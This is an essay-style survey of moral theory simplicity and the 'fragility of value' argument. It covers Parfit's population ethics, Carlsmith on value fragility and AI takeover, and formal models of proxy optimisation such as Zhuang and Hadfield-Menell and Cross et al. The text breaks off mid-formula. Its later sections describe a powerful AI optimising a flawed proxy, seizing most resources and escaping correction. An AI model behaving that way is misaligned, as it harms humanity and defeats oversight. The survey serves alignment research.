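In *Heuristics*, Williamson (2023) explains how everyone could be wrong about the same example. People judge examples with heuristics, which are quick rules of thumb, such as sniffing food to check whether it is still good. If all humans share a heuristic, they will share its errors, and thinking harder about a case may only mean applying the same heuristic more carefully. Williamson calls the false counterexamples that result "fool's counterexamples", and suggests that philosophers may have dismissed some simple, true theories because of them.

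A hedonist who dismisses the deceived man in this way must meet the high standard Williamson sets for such defences. He argues that anyone who defends the definition of knowledge as justified true belief must identify the heuristic at fault, give independent evidence that people use it, show that it produces the verdict, and explain why the word "knowledge" still refers to justified true belief. For hedonism, the heuristic might be the habit of expecting deception to end in pain, which could lead people to judge that the man is badly off. But the hedonist must also explain why "a good life" refers to a pleasant one even though people refuse to call the man's life good. Williamson knows of no promising attempt to defend the definition of knowledge in this way, and he thinks the definition was a bad theory anyway.

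Heuristics can also make morality look simpler than it is. Williamson describes weighing reasons as a heuristic that sometimes fails. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 12. One reliable witness tells you that it is 2, 4, 6 or 7, and another that it is 7, 8, 10 or 12. Each report alone is a good reason to bet that the number is even, but together they show that it is 7, which is odd. He thinks a court could make a similar mistake by adding what a black woman has suffered as a black person to what she has suffered as a woman, since she may face discrimination that neither figure includes. Correcting this heuristic would make a theory longer.

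How far the argument applies to ethics is unclear. Greco (2025) writes in *Timothy Williamson Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* that the book's case studies come from metaphysics, epistemology and the philosophy of language. In *Biting Bullets*, Greco extends the idea to utilitarians, who start from a simple principle and accept its consequences, even if that means pushing a man in front of a trolley. A particularist can keep every verdict but can't explain any of them by a general principle. This is a good reason to want a theory that rules out some verdicts, but a pluralist theory with five values and fixed weights also does that.

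Powers applies the worry to Kant, who told people to treat humanity in every person as an end but also accepted that husbands were superior to wives. Adding an exception for marriage would have made his theory match the judgements of those around him, and he might have suspected that those judgements were wrong because the exception was ad hoc. But someone equally suspicious of exceptions might have rejected the self-defence exception to a rule against killing. The structure of a theory doesn't show which exceptions are mistakes, and Powers accepts simplicity only as a tiebreaker between theories that are otherwise equally good.

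Scientists can test for overfitting on held-out data. Powers doubts that this would work in ethics, partly because it is unclear which cases to hold out. A forecaster can check predictions against the weather, but a philosopher can usually check a theory only against more intuitions. More judgements are the right test if the aim is to capture people's considered judgements, but a theory meant to capture moral truth could predict every new intuition and share all the errors. Williamson makes a similar point about AI programs with vast numbers of adjustable weights. A program trained on people's answers to thought experiments might predict their answers to new ones, but it would not show which answers are true.

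### Explaining intuitions away

Debunking arguments try to discredit an intuition by showing where it comes from. The best-known example concerns the intuition that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge. The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues found that dilemmas like this one engage brain areas associated with emotion more than dilemmas about turning the trolley do. In a later experiment, about a third of participants approved of pushing the man by hand, but about 60% approved of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. Greene and Peter Singer argue that people recoil from pushing because they evolved to react strongly to violence at close quarters, the only kind their distant ancestors could commit. Singer thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago. If he is right, a utilitarian theory need not match the intuition.

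Selim Berker objects that the brain scans contribute little to this argument. The important premise is that physical closeness makes no moral difference, which people accept because of another intuition. Even if closeness is irrelevant, the results don't discredit the whole reaction, since about 40% of participants still disapproved when they could use a switch.

Debunking may also remove intuitions that simple theories need. Animals that mind pain avoid injury, so natural selection would have led people to think pain bad whether or not it is. Guy Kahane argues that evolutionary debunking, once begun, threatens utilitarian judgements along with the ones utilitarians want to discard. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that selection would hardly favour the principle that everyone's good matters equally, since a parent who followed it would care no more for her own children than for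 strangers. They think that people grasp this principle by reason. But the principle doesn't specify what is good for anyone, so a hedonist still needs the judgement that the good is pleasure, which evolution could easily explain. If debunking removed every intuition, no verdicts would be left to match, and a theory of zero bits would fit as well as any other.

Michael Huemer proposes to keep some intuitions and distrust others. Zhao, in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, describes him as a realist who thinks that many intuitions may come from local prejudice, the wording of a question or other unreliable sources. Huemer gives special weight to abstract, formal intuitions such as transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Such intuitions do seem less likely to come from emotion or upbringing, but they rule out few theories of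 value. Hedonism and a pluralism with eighteen goods can both satisfy transitivity, so choosing between them still requires intuitions about what is good.

### Why the truth might be simple

Ross would have rejected this approach. He wrote that "loyalty to the facts is worth more than a symmetrical architectonic". Zhao asks why anyone should give up intuitions for a simpler theory, and finds a possible answer in science. If two students hand in identical essays, they probably worked together, because two people working separately would almost never write the same thing. An explanation with one cause is simpler than one with two, and it also makes the identical essays far more likely.

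Zhao applies this reasoning to the wrongness of acts such as injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return kindness. Suppose there are ten such kinds of act. If an independent duty governs each one, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong, and the actual pattern has a probability of 1 in 1,024. If wrongness depends on a single feature, such as causing suffering, there are as many patterns as candidate features. With twenty candidates, one of which fits the actual pattern, that pattern has a probability of 1 in 20. The single principle is then more likely to be true, unless pluralism was more than about 51 times as plausible to begin with.

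A simple principle will usually contradict some of our verdicts about particular kinds of act. Whether the verdicts favour pluralism or the principle then depends on how reliable they are. Suppose there are a hundred kinds of act and twenty candidate features, and the best single principle contradicts 30 of our verdicts. If each verdict independently has a 90% chance of being right, the evidence favours pluralism by more than a thousand to one. If the chance is 70%, it favours the single principle by more than a hundred to one. At 50%, the verdicts are no better than chance and give people no reason to change their view.

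These figures favor simplicity too much. They are calculated as if a pluralist regarded every pattern as equally likely, but Ross never thought injuring people might be fine. The calculation also treats errors as independent, although a shared bias could corrupt many verdicts at once. Finally, the result depends on how plausible a simple morality was at the start. Zhao suggests that naturalists, who regard moral facts as part of the natural world, will tend to expect simplicity because nature often has simple explanations. But his definition of realism also includes views on which moral truths depend on human minds. On those views, Yudkowsky's account of how evolution produced many separate drives is a reason to expect a complex morality.

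### Simplicity without moral facts

Anti-realists, who deny that there are robust moral truths, can't justify preferring simple theories by saying they are more likely to be true. Quasi-realists try to use the same argument without assuming such truths, by treating moral claims as expressions of attitudes. Zhao doubts that they can. An attitude such as disapproval can be stronger or weaker, but its strength seems to reflect how wrong a person thinks an act is, not how sure she is that it is wrong. Even if attitudes can also reflect confidence, it is unclear why they should obey the laws of probability.

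An anti-realist might instead prefer a simple theory because it is easier to use. But people make most everyday moral judgements without effort, while applying "maximise happiness" exactly can require a great deal of calculation. Nobody can say, either, how many intuitions we should give up for a theory that is easier to use.

A second reason not to match every intuition is fairness. Kagan rejects "dangling distinctions", moral distinctions that no deeper principle explains. He imagines a slaveholder who finds that skin colour predicts all his intuitions about whom to help, but this doesn't justify them. Rejecting every such distinction would make a theory much simpler. Zhao replies that most people, even on reflection, accept an unexplained difference between friends and strangers. They are also more certain that drowning someone is worse than letting him drown than they are of any general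 ban on dangling distinctions. Explanations must also stop somewhere, and Kagan's own theory leaves unexplained the distinction between producing the most good and failing to.

An anti-realist may also simply want a unified outlook. Jonathan Bennett said he looked for general principles because he wanted to be "whole and interconnected". Zhao doesn't object to this as a personal taste, but moral judgements also apply to other people. Someone who likes tidy theories, and for that reason alone blames a stranger for refusing to kill one person to save five, is imposing her taste on the stranger. Zhao concludes that large revisions to our moral judgements are probably unjustified if realism is false, though people can still give up particular judgements that they don't endorse on reflection.

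Even for realists, discovering that a simple moral theory is true may not settle the matter. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, grants that there are facts about what people ought to do, but argues that knowing them leaves open what to do. Someone convinced that hedonism is true could still ask whether to act on it or on a more complex theory that fits what they care about.

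Wei Dai has asked why people are drawn to simple moral theories when none fits everything they value. He suggests that people use a rule of thumb that if most of their intuitions fit a pattern, the rest are probably errors. The rule works well for judging the sizes of shapes. Someone who learns the formula for area and finds that it matches most of her guesses is right to correct the others. But Dai noticed that people who use the rule in ethics arrive at theories as different as utilitarianism and egoism. One explanation he offers is that a person adopts the first theory that fits well enough, and her intuitions then shift to match it. If so, two people with the same intuitions could reach different reflective equilibria because they read different books first, and the simplicity of their final values would partly result from how they reflected.

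### When judgements contradict each other

Sometimes moral judgements contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems that show such conflicts in population ethics, which compares outcomes where different numbers of people exist. An older and simpler conflict, due mainly to Derek Parfit, shows how these theorems work. In this example, a welfare level of 100 means an excellent life, and levels of 1 and 2 mean lives barely worth living.

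| Population | Who exists | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people | 100 each |
| B | The same 1,000 people, and 1,000,000 others | 101 each for the first group, 1 each for the others |
| C | The same 1,001,000 people as in B | 2 each |

B seems better than A, because everyone in A is better off in B, and the extra people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because it has the same people, more total welfare (2,002,000 against 1,101,000), and perfect equality. By transitivity, C is better than A. But most people think A is better than C, where everyone's life is barely worth living. Parfit used the name "the repugnant conclusion" for the view that populations like C are better.

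These three comparisons can't all be right if "better than" is transitive. A utilitarian who maximises total welfare accepts that C is better than A. One who maximises average welfare denies that B is better than A, because the average falls from 100 to about 1.1. A program could store all three comparisons, but they would violate transitivity.

Arrhenius uses conditions that are weaker, and so harder to reject, than assumptions such as the claim that adding people with poor lives can be an improvement. One requires only that a perfectly equal population be better than another of the same size in which everyone is worse off. He proves that no ranking of populations satisfies all of his conditions. He also proves a version of this result about which choices are permissible, so abandoning transitivity may not be enough to avoid the problem.

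These conflicts can be stable. A woman could give the same three verdicts about A, B and C every day of her life, whereas a participant in an experiment may choose one patient on Monday and another on Tuesday. Suppose she insists on transitivity, and a thousand of her verdicts include twenty such triangles, no two of which share a verdict. Every transitive ranking then contradicts at least twenty of her verdicts, so no transitive theory can match more than 98% of them, however long it is. If a theory had to match every verdict to be adequate, no transitive theory would be adequate.

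She must also decide which verdict to give up in each triangle. If her choices follow no pattern, recording them takes about 32 bits. If she always accepts the repugnant conclusion, one short rule describes them all, but she may find some of its verdicts much harder to accept than others.

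## The argument that value is fragile

The fragility of value is the claim that a powerful agent strongly optimising for slightly wrong values would produce an outcome of little or no value. A theory with the same small errors may still serve well enough for ordinary decisions. Yudkowsky's argument needs the claim that value is fragile as well as the claim that it is complex. If human values take a long description, anyone who writes one down will probably make mistakes, and fragility would make those mistakes disastrous.

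A complex theory need not be fragile. Suppose a librarian can save half of her million books from a flood. She gives each book a score from 0 to 1,023, and the scores follow no pattern, so recording them takes ten million bits. If her helper works from a copy with 100 wrong scores, he will save at most 100 wrong books. If the scores are spread evenly over the range, these mistakes reduce the value saved by less than 0.03%.

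A theory can be fragile without being complex. Hedonism is simple, but if a programmer writes it into a machine with one minus sign in the wrong place, the machine will maximize pain instead of pleasure.

Even the librarian's list is safe against only some errors. If it mistakenly gave 1,023 points to every sheet of blank paper, and the helper had plenty of it, he could fill the lorry with paper and leave all the books behind.

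### Three omissions

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) imagines minds that have almost all human values but lack one. The first lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but it has done neither, and has in effect become its own experience machine. The last mind places no value on conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky admits that he isn't sure such a mind is possible.)

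He would welcome a galaxy full of strange, nonhuman beings with pleasures he could not imagine, but he thinks such a future will come about only if somebody values it.

Yudkowsky claims that several omissions would each destroy all value, but adds that "not every single blow" would do so. A mind that had everything on Frankena's list except a concern for its reputation might produce a very good future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An Even Deeper Atheism*, quotes him making the broader claim that if someone starts mutating an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of the result falls off rapidly. The three omissions give little support to this claim, because each removes a whole value, whereas a random mutation might only slightly change how much weight a value gets.

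Whether an omission ruins the future also depends on how values combine. Suppose the mind without boredom replays one wonderful hour a trillion times. A hedonist will say it has a trillion wonderful hours and is missing nothing. If only the first hour counts, the future has about a trillionth of the value that a trillion different wonderful hours would have. Yudkowsky's examples therefore rely on something like Moore's organic unities, in which pleasure is worth little without novelty or a real object. Carlsmith dislikes experience machines, but he would give up a lot to get a universe of them instead of a universe of paperclips, the usual example of an outcome with no human value.

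### Whether any capable agent would seek novelty

Critics on LessWrong have objected that boredom doesn't need a place in a theory of value, because any capable agent would seek novelty as a means to its other goals. An agent that always uses the same method never discovers a better one. A gold-mining machine, for example, would not tire of digging, but it would give up research that had stopped producing results. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* offers some support from psychology, proposing that boredom is a signal that helps people balance trying new actions (exploration) against using the best action they know (exploitation).

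Yudkowsky agrees that boredom evolved because exploring was useful, but he argues that an efficient agent explores only as long as it expects to benefit from the search. If there are a million ways to spend a day, a mind that expects to live for a trillion days can try each one in a millionth of its time, then repeat the best one for the rest. People, by contrast, want new experiences even when they are unlikely to find better ones. The psychological work fits this, since it suggests that seeking information may have acquired a value of its own.

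The critics answer that an agent with a hard enough task never runs out of things to explore. Colonising a galaxy, for instance, would keep raising new problems. That may be true, but only the engineering would vary. An agent that colonised the galaxy to produce one experience as often as possible would still be producing the same experience each time.

Human boredom is also selective, which a rough copy could miss. Yudkowsky points out that nobody wants to become bored with breathing, and that changing the colour of a video game level's pixels doesn't make the level new. An agent that counted a change of colour as novelty could fill the future with what people would regard as a single game. How much people value novelty for itself is less certain. One reader objected that many people happily spend years repeating what works, and want a new car mainly for status. Wei Dai doubted that his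 own boredom would survive reflection.

### Why theories that agree on ordinary cases come apart

Two theories can reach very different extremes even if neither leaves out anything obvious. Hedonism and desire theories are a good example, because people mostly want things that they enjoy. Here are some invented scores for five outcomes:

| Outcome | Pleasure | Satisfied desires |
|---|---|---|
| A village has no clean water | 10 | 12 |
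| The village gets clean water | 40 | 45 |
| The village gets clean water and a good school | 55 | 60 |
| A machine creates minds in constant bliss that want nothing | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| A machine creates minds that want one trivial thing, get it and feel nothing | 0 | 1,000,000 |

If only the first three outcomes are possible, a hedonist can let a desire theorist choose for her and lose nothing. If all five are possible, the desire theorist will choose the last, and the hedonist will get none of the million units of pleasure she could have had.

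The writer Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through several stations and then end on opposite sides of the map. Philosophers designed the theories to fit the same familiar cases, so their agreement on those cases is weak evidence of what they will imply about unfamiliar ones.

Carlsmith thinks the closest thing to a general argument for fragility is "extremal Goodhart", a version of the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. A proxy may track true value well among the outcomes that a weak agent can reach. A powerful agent searches a far larger set, where the proxy may stop tracking true value. If the two are completely unrelated in that larger set, we should expect the outcome with the highest proxy score to be about as good as one picked at random.

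As Carlsmith says, this argument is incomplete because someone still has to explain when and why the connection breaks down. Not every error breaks it. For example, a proxy that matched the true theory except for a slight preference for blue buildings would presumably lead to an excellent future with a lot of blue buildings.

The argument also assumes that a random outcome is worth very little. Atoms scattered at random contain no friendship or music, but they contain no suffering either. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might be content with either random atoms or a universe of paperclips.

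### How different the values are and how hard agents pursue them

In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith (2024) states the claim for any two agents: if their values differ slightly, a future that one of them optimises intensely will be worth little to the other. The claim can also be true in only one direction. Suppose Ann wants at least one paperclip to exist, and Bob wants as many as possible. Ann would be satisfied with Bob's ideal future, but Bob could be very unhappy with hers.

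The claim that value is fragile is different from the claim that agents who start with slightly different values will still differ after reflection, though people often confuse the two. Suppose two sisters disagree a little about how much art matters. They have reason to fear each other's ideal futures only if their disagreement survives reflection and value is fragile. If value is not fragile, each would love the other's ideal future even if they still disagreed. Carlsmith guesses that small variations on a single person would often end up with the same values.

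Carlsmith also asks whether fragility requires extreme optimisation. Even a moderate effort to make paperclips produces very little that people care about, but wanting paperclips is very different from having human values. Average and total utilitarianism are much closer to each other. Their supporters would give similar advice about preventing malaria and would disagree sharply only over unusual options, such as creating the vast population in Parfit's example. Carlsmith thinks that for values this similar, fragility probably does require somewhat extreme optimisation, though how extreme is an open question.

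Many people feel that a future with many competing agents would be safer than one with a single ruler. Carlsmith has not found a strong argument for this. If one agent wants paperclips, another staples and a third thumb-tacks, they might divide the universe between them, and people would find every part worthless. With more agents, it is more likely that one shares our values, but not much more likely if the match must be very close. Competition might even make things worse, and Carlsmith has discussed in a talk whether good values would survive it.

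One reader replied with the case of an entirely selfish man. Other people want different things and are collectively billions of times more powerful, yet they usually let him keep his house and live as he likes. This shows how laws and customs can protect someone whose values differ from other people's. But the man has some resources, whereas Carlsmith is asking about someone whose values get no share of power at all.

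Some values can be mostly satisfied with a small share of resources. If a group could get 90% of what it wants from a billionth of the universe, its neighbours could give it that share and lose almost nothing. If the value it gets rises in proportion to its resources, the same share gives it only a billionth of what it wants. Agents can also give some weight to how things go by others' standards, and Carlsmith thinks this sort of niceness could make the fragility claim false between them.

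### Fragility between people

Carlsmith's *An Even Deeper Atheism* applies the argument to human beings. Some of his friends would happily accept a future that repeats the best experience forever, or one in which everyone lives on an experience machine. Yudkowsky uses both as examples of worthless futures. If Carlsmith's friends would still hold these views after reflection, they stand in roughly the same relation to Yudkowsky as an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

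The problem can arise between people who agree on nearly everything. Suppose a group of classical utilitarians splits over which exact state of mind is the best pleasure, and each faction wants to fill the universe with its own. If a small change in a theory of happiness removes nearly all the value from the future it recommends, each faction should regard the other's ideal future as almost worthless. By the same reasoning, a woman should not trust even herself next year, since reading a book or falling in love may change her values a little.

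People's values may converge after reflection because people have similar brains and upbringings, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. And if facts don't correct an AI's goals, as Yudkowsky argues, they may not correct people's either.

Carlsmith expects that a great many people, given unlimited power, would create a future far better than one full of paperclips, and he does not conclude that people should distrust everyone. But anyone who agrees with him must either reject the claim that every small difference in values is disastrous or explain why differences between people are less dangerous than those between people and AIs.

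A commenter on the essay argued that the same reasoning would make ordinary population growth bad for those already alive, because each newcomer has different values and reduces everyone else's share of power. Hardly anyone thinks that eight billion people are worse off than 800 million would be for that reason. The comparison doesn't refute fragility, since no newcomer gets to rearrange the universe, but it suggests that much of the danger depends on assuming that somebody will. Carlsmith similarly says that the problem looks more like one of the balance of power than one of values.

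### Learning faces without losing the nose

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, doubts that realistic errors in a theory of value would resemble Yudkowsky's omissions. One could argue in the same way that human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. But programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A full description of what faces look like would be very long, yet the programs learn it well enough that most of their pictures pass as real. Grace expects learned theories of value to have similarly small errors, and so to do much better than theories that people write by hand.

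Her comparison is a good reply to anyone who infers from complexity alone that a learned theory will miss something essential. It is less convincing about what happens when an agent optimises for the theory. A program that generates typical faces stays close to the photographs it learned from. But a program could instead learn to score how face-like a picture is, and a powerful search could then look for the highest-scoring picture. When researchers search without further constraints for images that strongly activate parts of a neural network, they tend to get noise and meaningless fine patterns, which a person may not recognise as anything.

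Both results can hold for the same subject. A learned score can be accurate on almost every picture anyone would take but badly wrong on a few strange ones. A search for the highest-scoring picture might find those strange ones, even though a typical sample would never include them. Grace's optimism is therefore more reasonable for an agent that imitates good human choices than for one that searches for the outcome with the highest learned score.

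In the discussion of Grace's view, AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that the strange failures may come from poor data. A system that could touch trees and walk around them, as well as see pictures, might learn nearly the same concept of a tree as people have. Researcher John Wentworth found this plausible for trees but not for values. People can't say exactly what their values are, so he doubts they could check whether a machine had learned them.

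### Sensitivity to a particular kind of change

The AI researcher Alex Turner reviewed this debate and concluded that the question was incomplete. He treats fragility as a measure of sensitivity, meaning how much worse the future becomes by human standards when someone changes the goals of the process shaping it. Until we specify both the process and the kind of change, "value is fragile" is neither true nor false.

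For an agent that fully achieves its goal, we can write the loss as

loss = u(x*) − u(x′),

where u is the true theory of value, x* is the best outcome according to u, and x′ is the outcome that the agent chooses because it is best according to its proxy u′. Value is fragile under a class of changes if typical proxies in that class lose nearly everything. Replacing the agent with one that stops at a good enough outcome changes the process, so it can change the answer even if the error in the proxy stays the same.

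Wentworth prefers to ask which measure of distance makes value fragile, because people mean different things when they call a proxy "slightly" wrong:

- By the number of words that differ, "make people happy" is very close to "make people look happy", though the second could lead to a world of forced smiles.
- By the share of cases on which they disagree, a proxy that is wrong only about the outcome it ranks highest is very close to the truth, but it can still lose everything.
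- By the largest error on any outcome, a proxy that is never wrong by more than one point out of a hundred can cost at most two points.

Value is robust under the last measure, but nobody knows how to check a theory against every possible outcome. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* proves, for several measures, that a catastrophic proxy can pass some tests of closeness but not others. It does not show how likely training is to produce such a proxy. The distance between concepts also matters, because two descriptions that seem nearly identical to a person may be far apart in a machine's representation of the world, or vice versa.

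### The premises of a full argument

Even if value is fragile under some kinds of change, the conclusion that a slightly wrong moral theory will ruin the actual future requires several further premises, and some of them have much stronger evidence than others.

1. *Someone with slightly wrong values will control most of the world's resources.* No person has ever had this much power, partly because people have always checked one another's. Those who accept the premise expect advanced AI to end this balance. That is a forecast about technology and politics, and no theory of value can establish it.
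2. *That agent will optimise hard for its goals.* Carlsmith thinks this is often assumed too quickly. An agent could also care about following rules, care only about the near future, or get nearly everything it wants from a few resources. People who build such an agent might deliberately limit how hard it optimises.
3. *Its values will be wrong in a way that matters.* The omissions of novelty, reality and consciousness show that such errors are possible, at least for people who value those things. Generated faces suggest that learning avoids crude omissions, but images that maximise a learned score suggest that other errors remain.
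4. *The outcome it prefers will be nearly worthless.* Turner notes the gap between a future that nobody has optimised for human values and one that contains almost nothing of worth. His bridge is that good lives use resources, and that most goals have better uses for them. This is convincing for an agent that wants paperclips. It is much weaker for one with a slightly mistaken theory of human welfare, since such an agent would want to spend the resources on people or on something like them. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, in *Extinction Risks from AI*, formulate a still stronger claim, that pursuing virtually any specified goal to the extreme would lead to human extinction. They present it as a hypothesis, and ask which formal models would be suitable for studying it.
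5. *Nobody will correct the error in time.* Yudkowsky argues that once human values have lost their influence, nothing will be left that wants to restore them. Grace replies that people might keep improving AI systems while those systems gradually gain influence, so what matters is which happens faster. An agent that respected people's wish to stay in control might also ask before doing anything irreversible, which would give them a chance to point out the mistake.

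## Mathematical models of fragile value

Some simple arithmetic shows how much fragility depends on the way values combine. Imagine a future with twenty components, such as friendship, knowledge and freedom, each scored as a share of the best it could be. If every component reaches 90%, their average is 90%, but their product is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If one component is zero and the other nineteen are complete, the average is 95% and the product is zero. So a person who thinks value is the average can afford to forget a component. If she thinks it is the product, she can't, and twenty small shortfalls will also cost her most of the value. (Moore's organic unities fall in between, since a missing part can spoil some wholes and hardly affect others.)

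In these figures, the forgotten component merely stays at zero. An agent with the wrong theory may do more harm than that by taking resources from whatever its theory leaves out.

### Leaving out a value that competes for resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a simple model of fragile value. A person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. She gives a robot a proxy for her values that counts only some of these attributes. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level.

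The robot raises the proxy as far as it can. If the world settles into one state, every attribute the proxy leaves out will be at its lowest level. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy counts, and get a better score.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, works through a case with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, neither attribute can fall below zero, and the resource limit is

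2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20,

so each extra unit of happiness costs twice as much as the one before. The best possible state has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If the proxy counts only happiness, the robot ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. A world that started with 3 of each has then fallen from 6 to 4.25. But a world that started with 2 of each has risen from 4 to 4.25, although all its beauty is gone.

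The loss can be much larger if beauty can go below zero. If its lowest level is −10, the robot will reduce it to that level to gain another 0.07 units of happiness, and the total will be about −5.7.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level, under two conditions. First, for every value threshold, the set of states that meet the threshold and satisfy the resource limit must be compact (closed and bounded), even when the lowest levels of the attributes are ignored. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, the lowest level of an omitted attribute must be low enough.

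Compactness fails if the attributes always trade at a fixed rate. Suppose the limit is x + y ≤ 5 and true value is x + 2y. Each unit of y requires giving up one unit of x but is worth two units of x, so a robot that maximizes only y also maximizes true value.

Neth accepts the proof that omitted attributes fall to their lowest levels, but he has two criticisms of the larger result. First, it doesn't show that optimising a proxy will make things worse, because the lowest levels may not be low enough. Second, compactness excludes every theory on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. For example, one could rescale x + y to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the order of any two states. The robot would end up in the same corner, but compactness would fail.

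He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance, the weaker one, requires every best possible state to have at least one omitted attribute above its lowest level. The state that the proxy ranks highest is then never the best. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is above its lowest level now, and that every possible state where that attribute is at its lowest is worse than the present. Optimising the proxy must then leave the world worse than it started, at least in the long run. In the example with no negative beauty, Actual Balance holds if the world starts with 3 of each attribute but not if it starts with 2.

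Both conditions are plausible if the omitted values matter a lot, but they are claims about value that can't be proved mathematically. Someone who would accept an ugly world in exchange for enough extra happiness denies Actual Balance.

The model can also be used to find remedies. A robot that must leave beauty at 3 can still raise happiness from 3 to 3.58, for a total of 6.58, which is very close to the best possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the world can reach the best state if the person also keeps revising which attributes the proxy counts. Neth objects that the person would have to measure every attribute to do this, and would hardly need a proxy if she could. He thinks it more realistic to stop the robot when things start getting worse, though people may notice too late.

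### One wrong state

Leaving out a whole value is a large mistake. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a proxy can still be disastrous when it is right about almost every state of the world.

They define an optimiser as a rule that takes a value function g, a starting probability for each state and a level of power k, and returns new probabilities. With no power, the probabilities stay as they were. As power grows, the expected value of g never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability is on states that g ranks at or near the top. One example multiplies the starting probability p(x) of each state by an exponential factor:

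P(x) = p(x)e^(k g(x)) / Σ p(y)e^(k g(y)),

where the sum over all states y makes the probabilities add up to 1. A proxy is catastrophic if, for every optimiser and every set of starting probabilities, expected true value approaches its lowest possible level as power grows without limit.

Their first theorem is about a finite number of states N, each with a true value from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best imaginable). A proxy passes the test if it disagrees with the true values on no more than a share β of the states. If no state is perfect, with a true value of 1, and the states are not all equally good, a catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when

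β ≥ 1/N.

The catastrophic proxy matches the true values in every state except the worst, which it scores as 1, so a test that tolerates even one wrong state is too weak.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. If both trains turn, they crash.

| Switches | True value | Catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
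| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

If the four states start out equally likely and the agent follows the exponential rule, expected true value is 0.50 at zero power and 0.49 when k is 1. It drops to 0.26 when k is 10 and to 0.006 when k is 50, by which point a crash is 99% likely. A weak agent would do little worse than chance, so testing one might not reveal the problem. Thirty switches have over a billion possible settings, and a wrong score for one of them would be enough to cause this failure.

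The result depends partly on the scale. When some states are perfect and the true values include at least three levels, a catastrophic proxy must give wrong scores to all the perfect states and one other state. If it scored any perfect state correctly, some optimisers would choose that state. In the railway example, no state is perfect because the best setting scores only 0.9. If that setting counted as 1, a crash with a score of 1 would only tie with it, so a catastrophic proxy would need two wrong scores out of four.

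Cross and colleagues also consider a continuous world, where a state is a point in a cube with any number of dimensions and value changes without jumps. A proxy passes if, for a randomly drawn state, the chance that it is wrong by more than α is less than β. However small α and β are, some catastrophic proxy passes. It closely follows the true values except in a very thin spike that rises to 1 at the worst state.

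Limiting how steeply a proxy may rise helps a good deal to rule out thin spikes in one dimension, where a spike of height 1 with sides of slope 10 takes up a fifth of the space. In twenty dimensions, an equally steep spike can take up less than a trillionth of the space, so random tests would almost never find it.

### Right values, wrong weights

A short theory can also go wrong without omitting any attributes. Neth points out that a simplified proxy may still respond to all of them. For example, someone who knows that value is a weighted sum of happiness and beauty, but doesn't know the weights, might add the two unweighted. Such a theory saves bits by leaving out the weights rather than an attribute.

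Errors of this kind can be mild. In the earlier world with at most 20 units of resources, where true value is x + y, a proxy that counts happiness double leads the robot to produce 3.74 units of happiness and 2.74 of beauty. The total, 6.47, is less than 3% below the best possible. The robot gives up beauty entirely only if the proxy weights happiness at least 19 times as heavily as beauty, and even then it achieves 64% of the possible value. If true value were the product of the two attributes, doubling the weight on happiness would lose 7% of the achievable value, and giving up beauty would lose all of it.

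Cross and colleagues study proxies that increase with every attribute people care about. They prove that if the possible levels of the attributes are limited, then for any state on the frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls, some such proxy ranks that state first. How much harm optimizing such a proxy can do therefore depends on how bad the worst state on the frontier is. In their example, a restaurant's agent, like its owners, cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it weights them wrongly, it may serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

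Getting the list right still provides some protection, because the agent ends up on the frontier and wastes nothing. Such a proxy can reduce value to its minimum only if the worst possible state is on the frontier, which Cross and colleagues think is possible but unnatural.

### Which errors are likely

These theorems all show that catastrophic proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't show how likely training is to produce one. They expect that most natural proxies that pass a strict test would be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require a probability for each proxy that training might produce. Cross and colleagues suggest giving simpler functions higher probabilities, but the results would then depend on the language used to measure simplicity, just as description length does.

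Random errors would rarely lead a powerful agent to the worst state, but they can leave it doing no better than chance. Suppose a billion states have true values between 0 and 0.9, with an average of 0.5, and one in a million, chosen at random, receives a random score between 0 and 1. About a thousand scores will be wrong, and the highest of these will almost certainly be above 0.9. The agent will therefore choose a state whose score is wrong. That state's true value will be about 0.5 on average, the same as if the agent had picked a state blindly.

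Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors like these when neither value nor error has an upper limit. They write the proxy score as

U = V + X,

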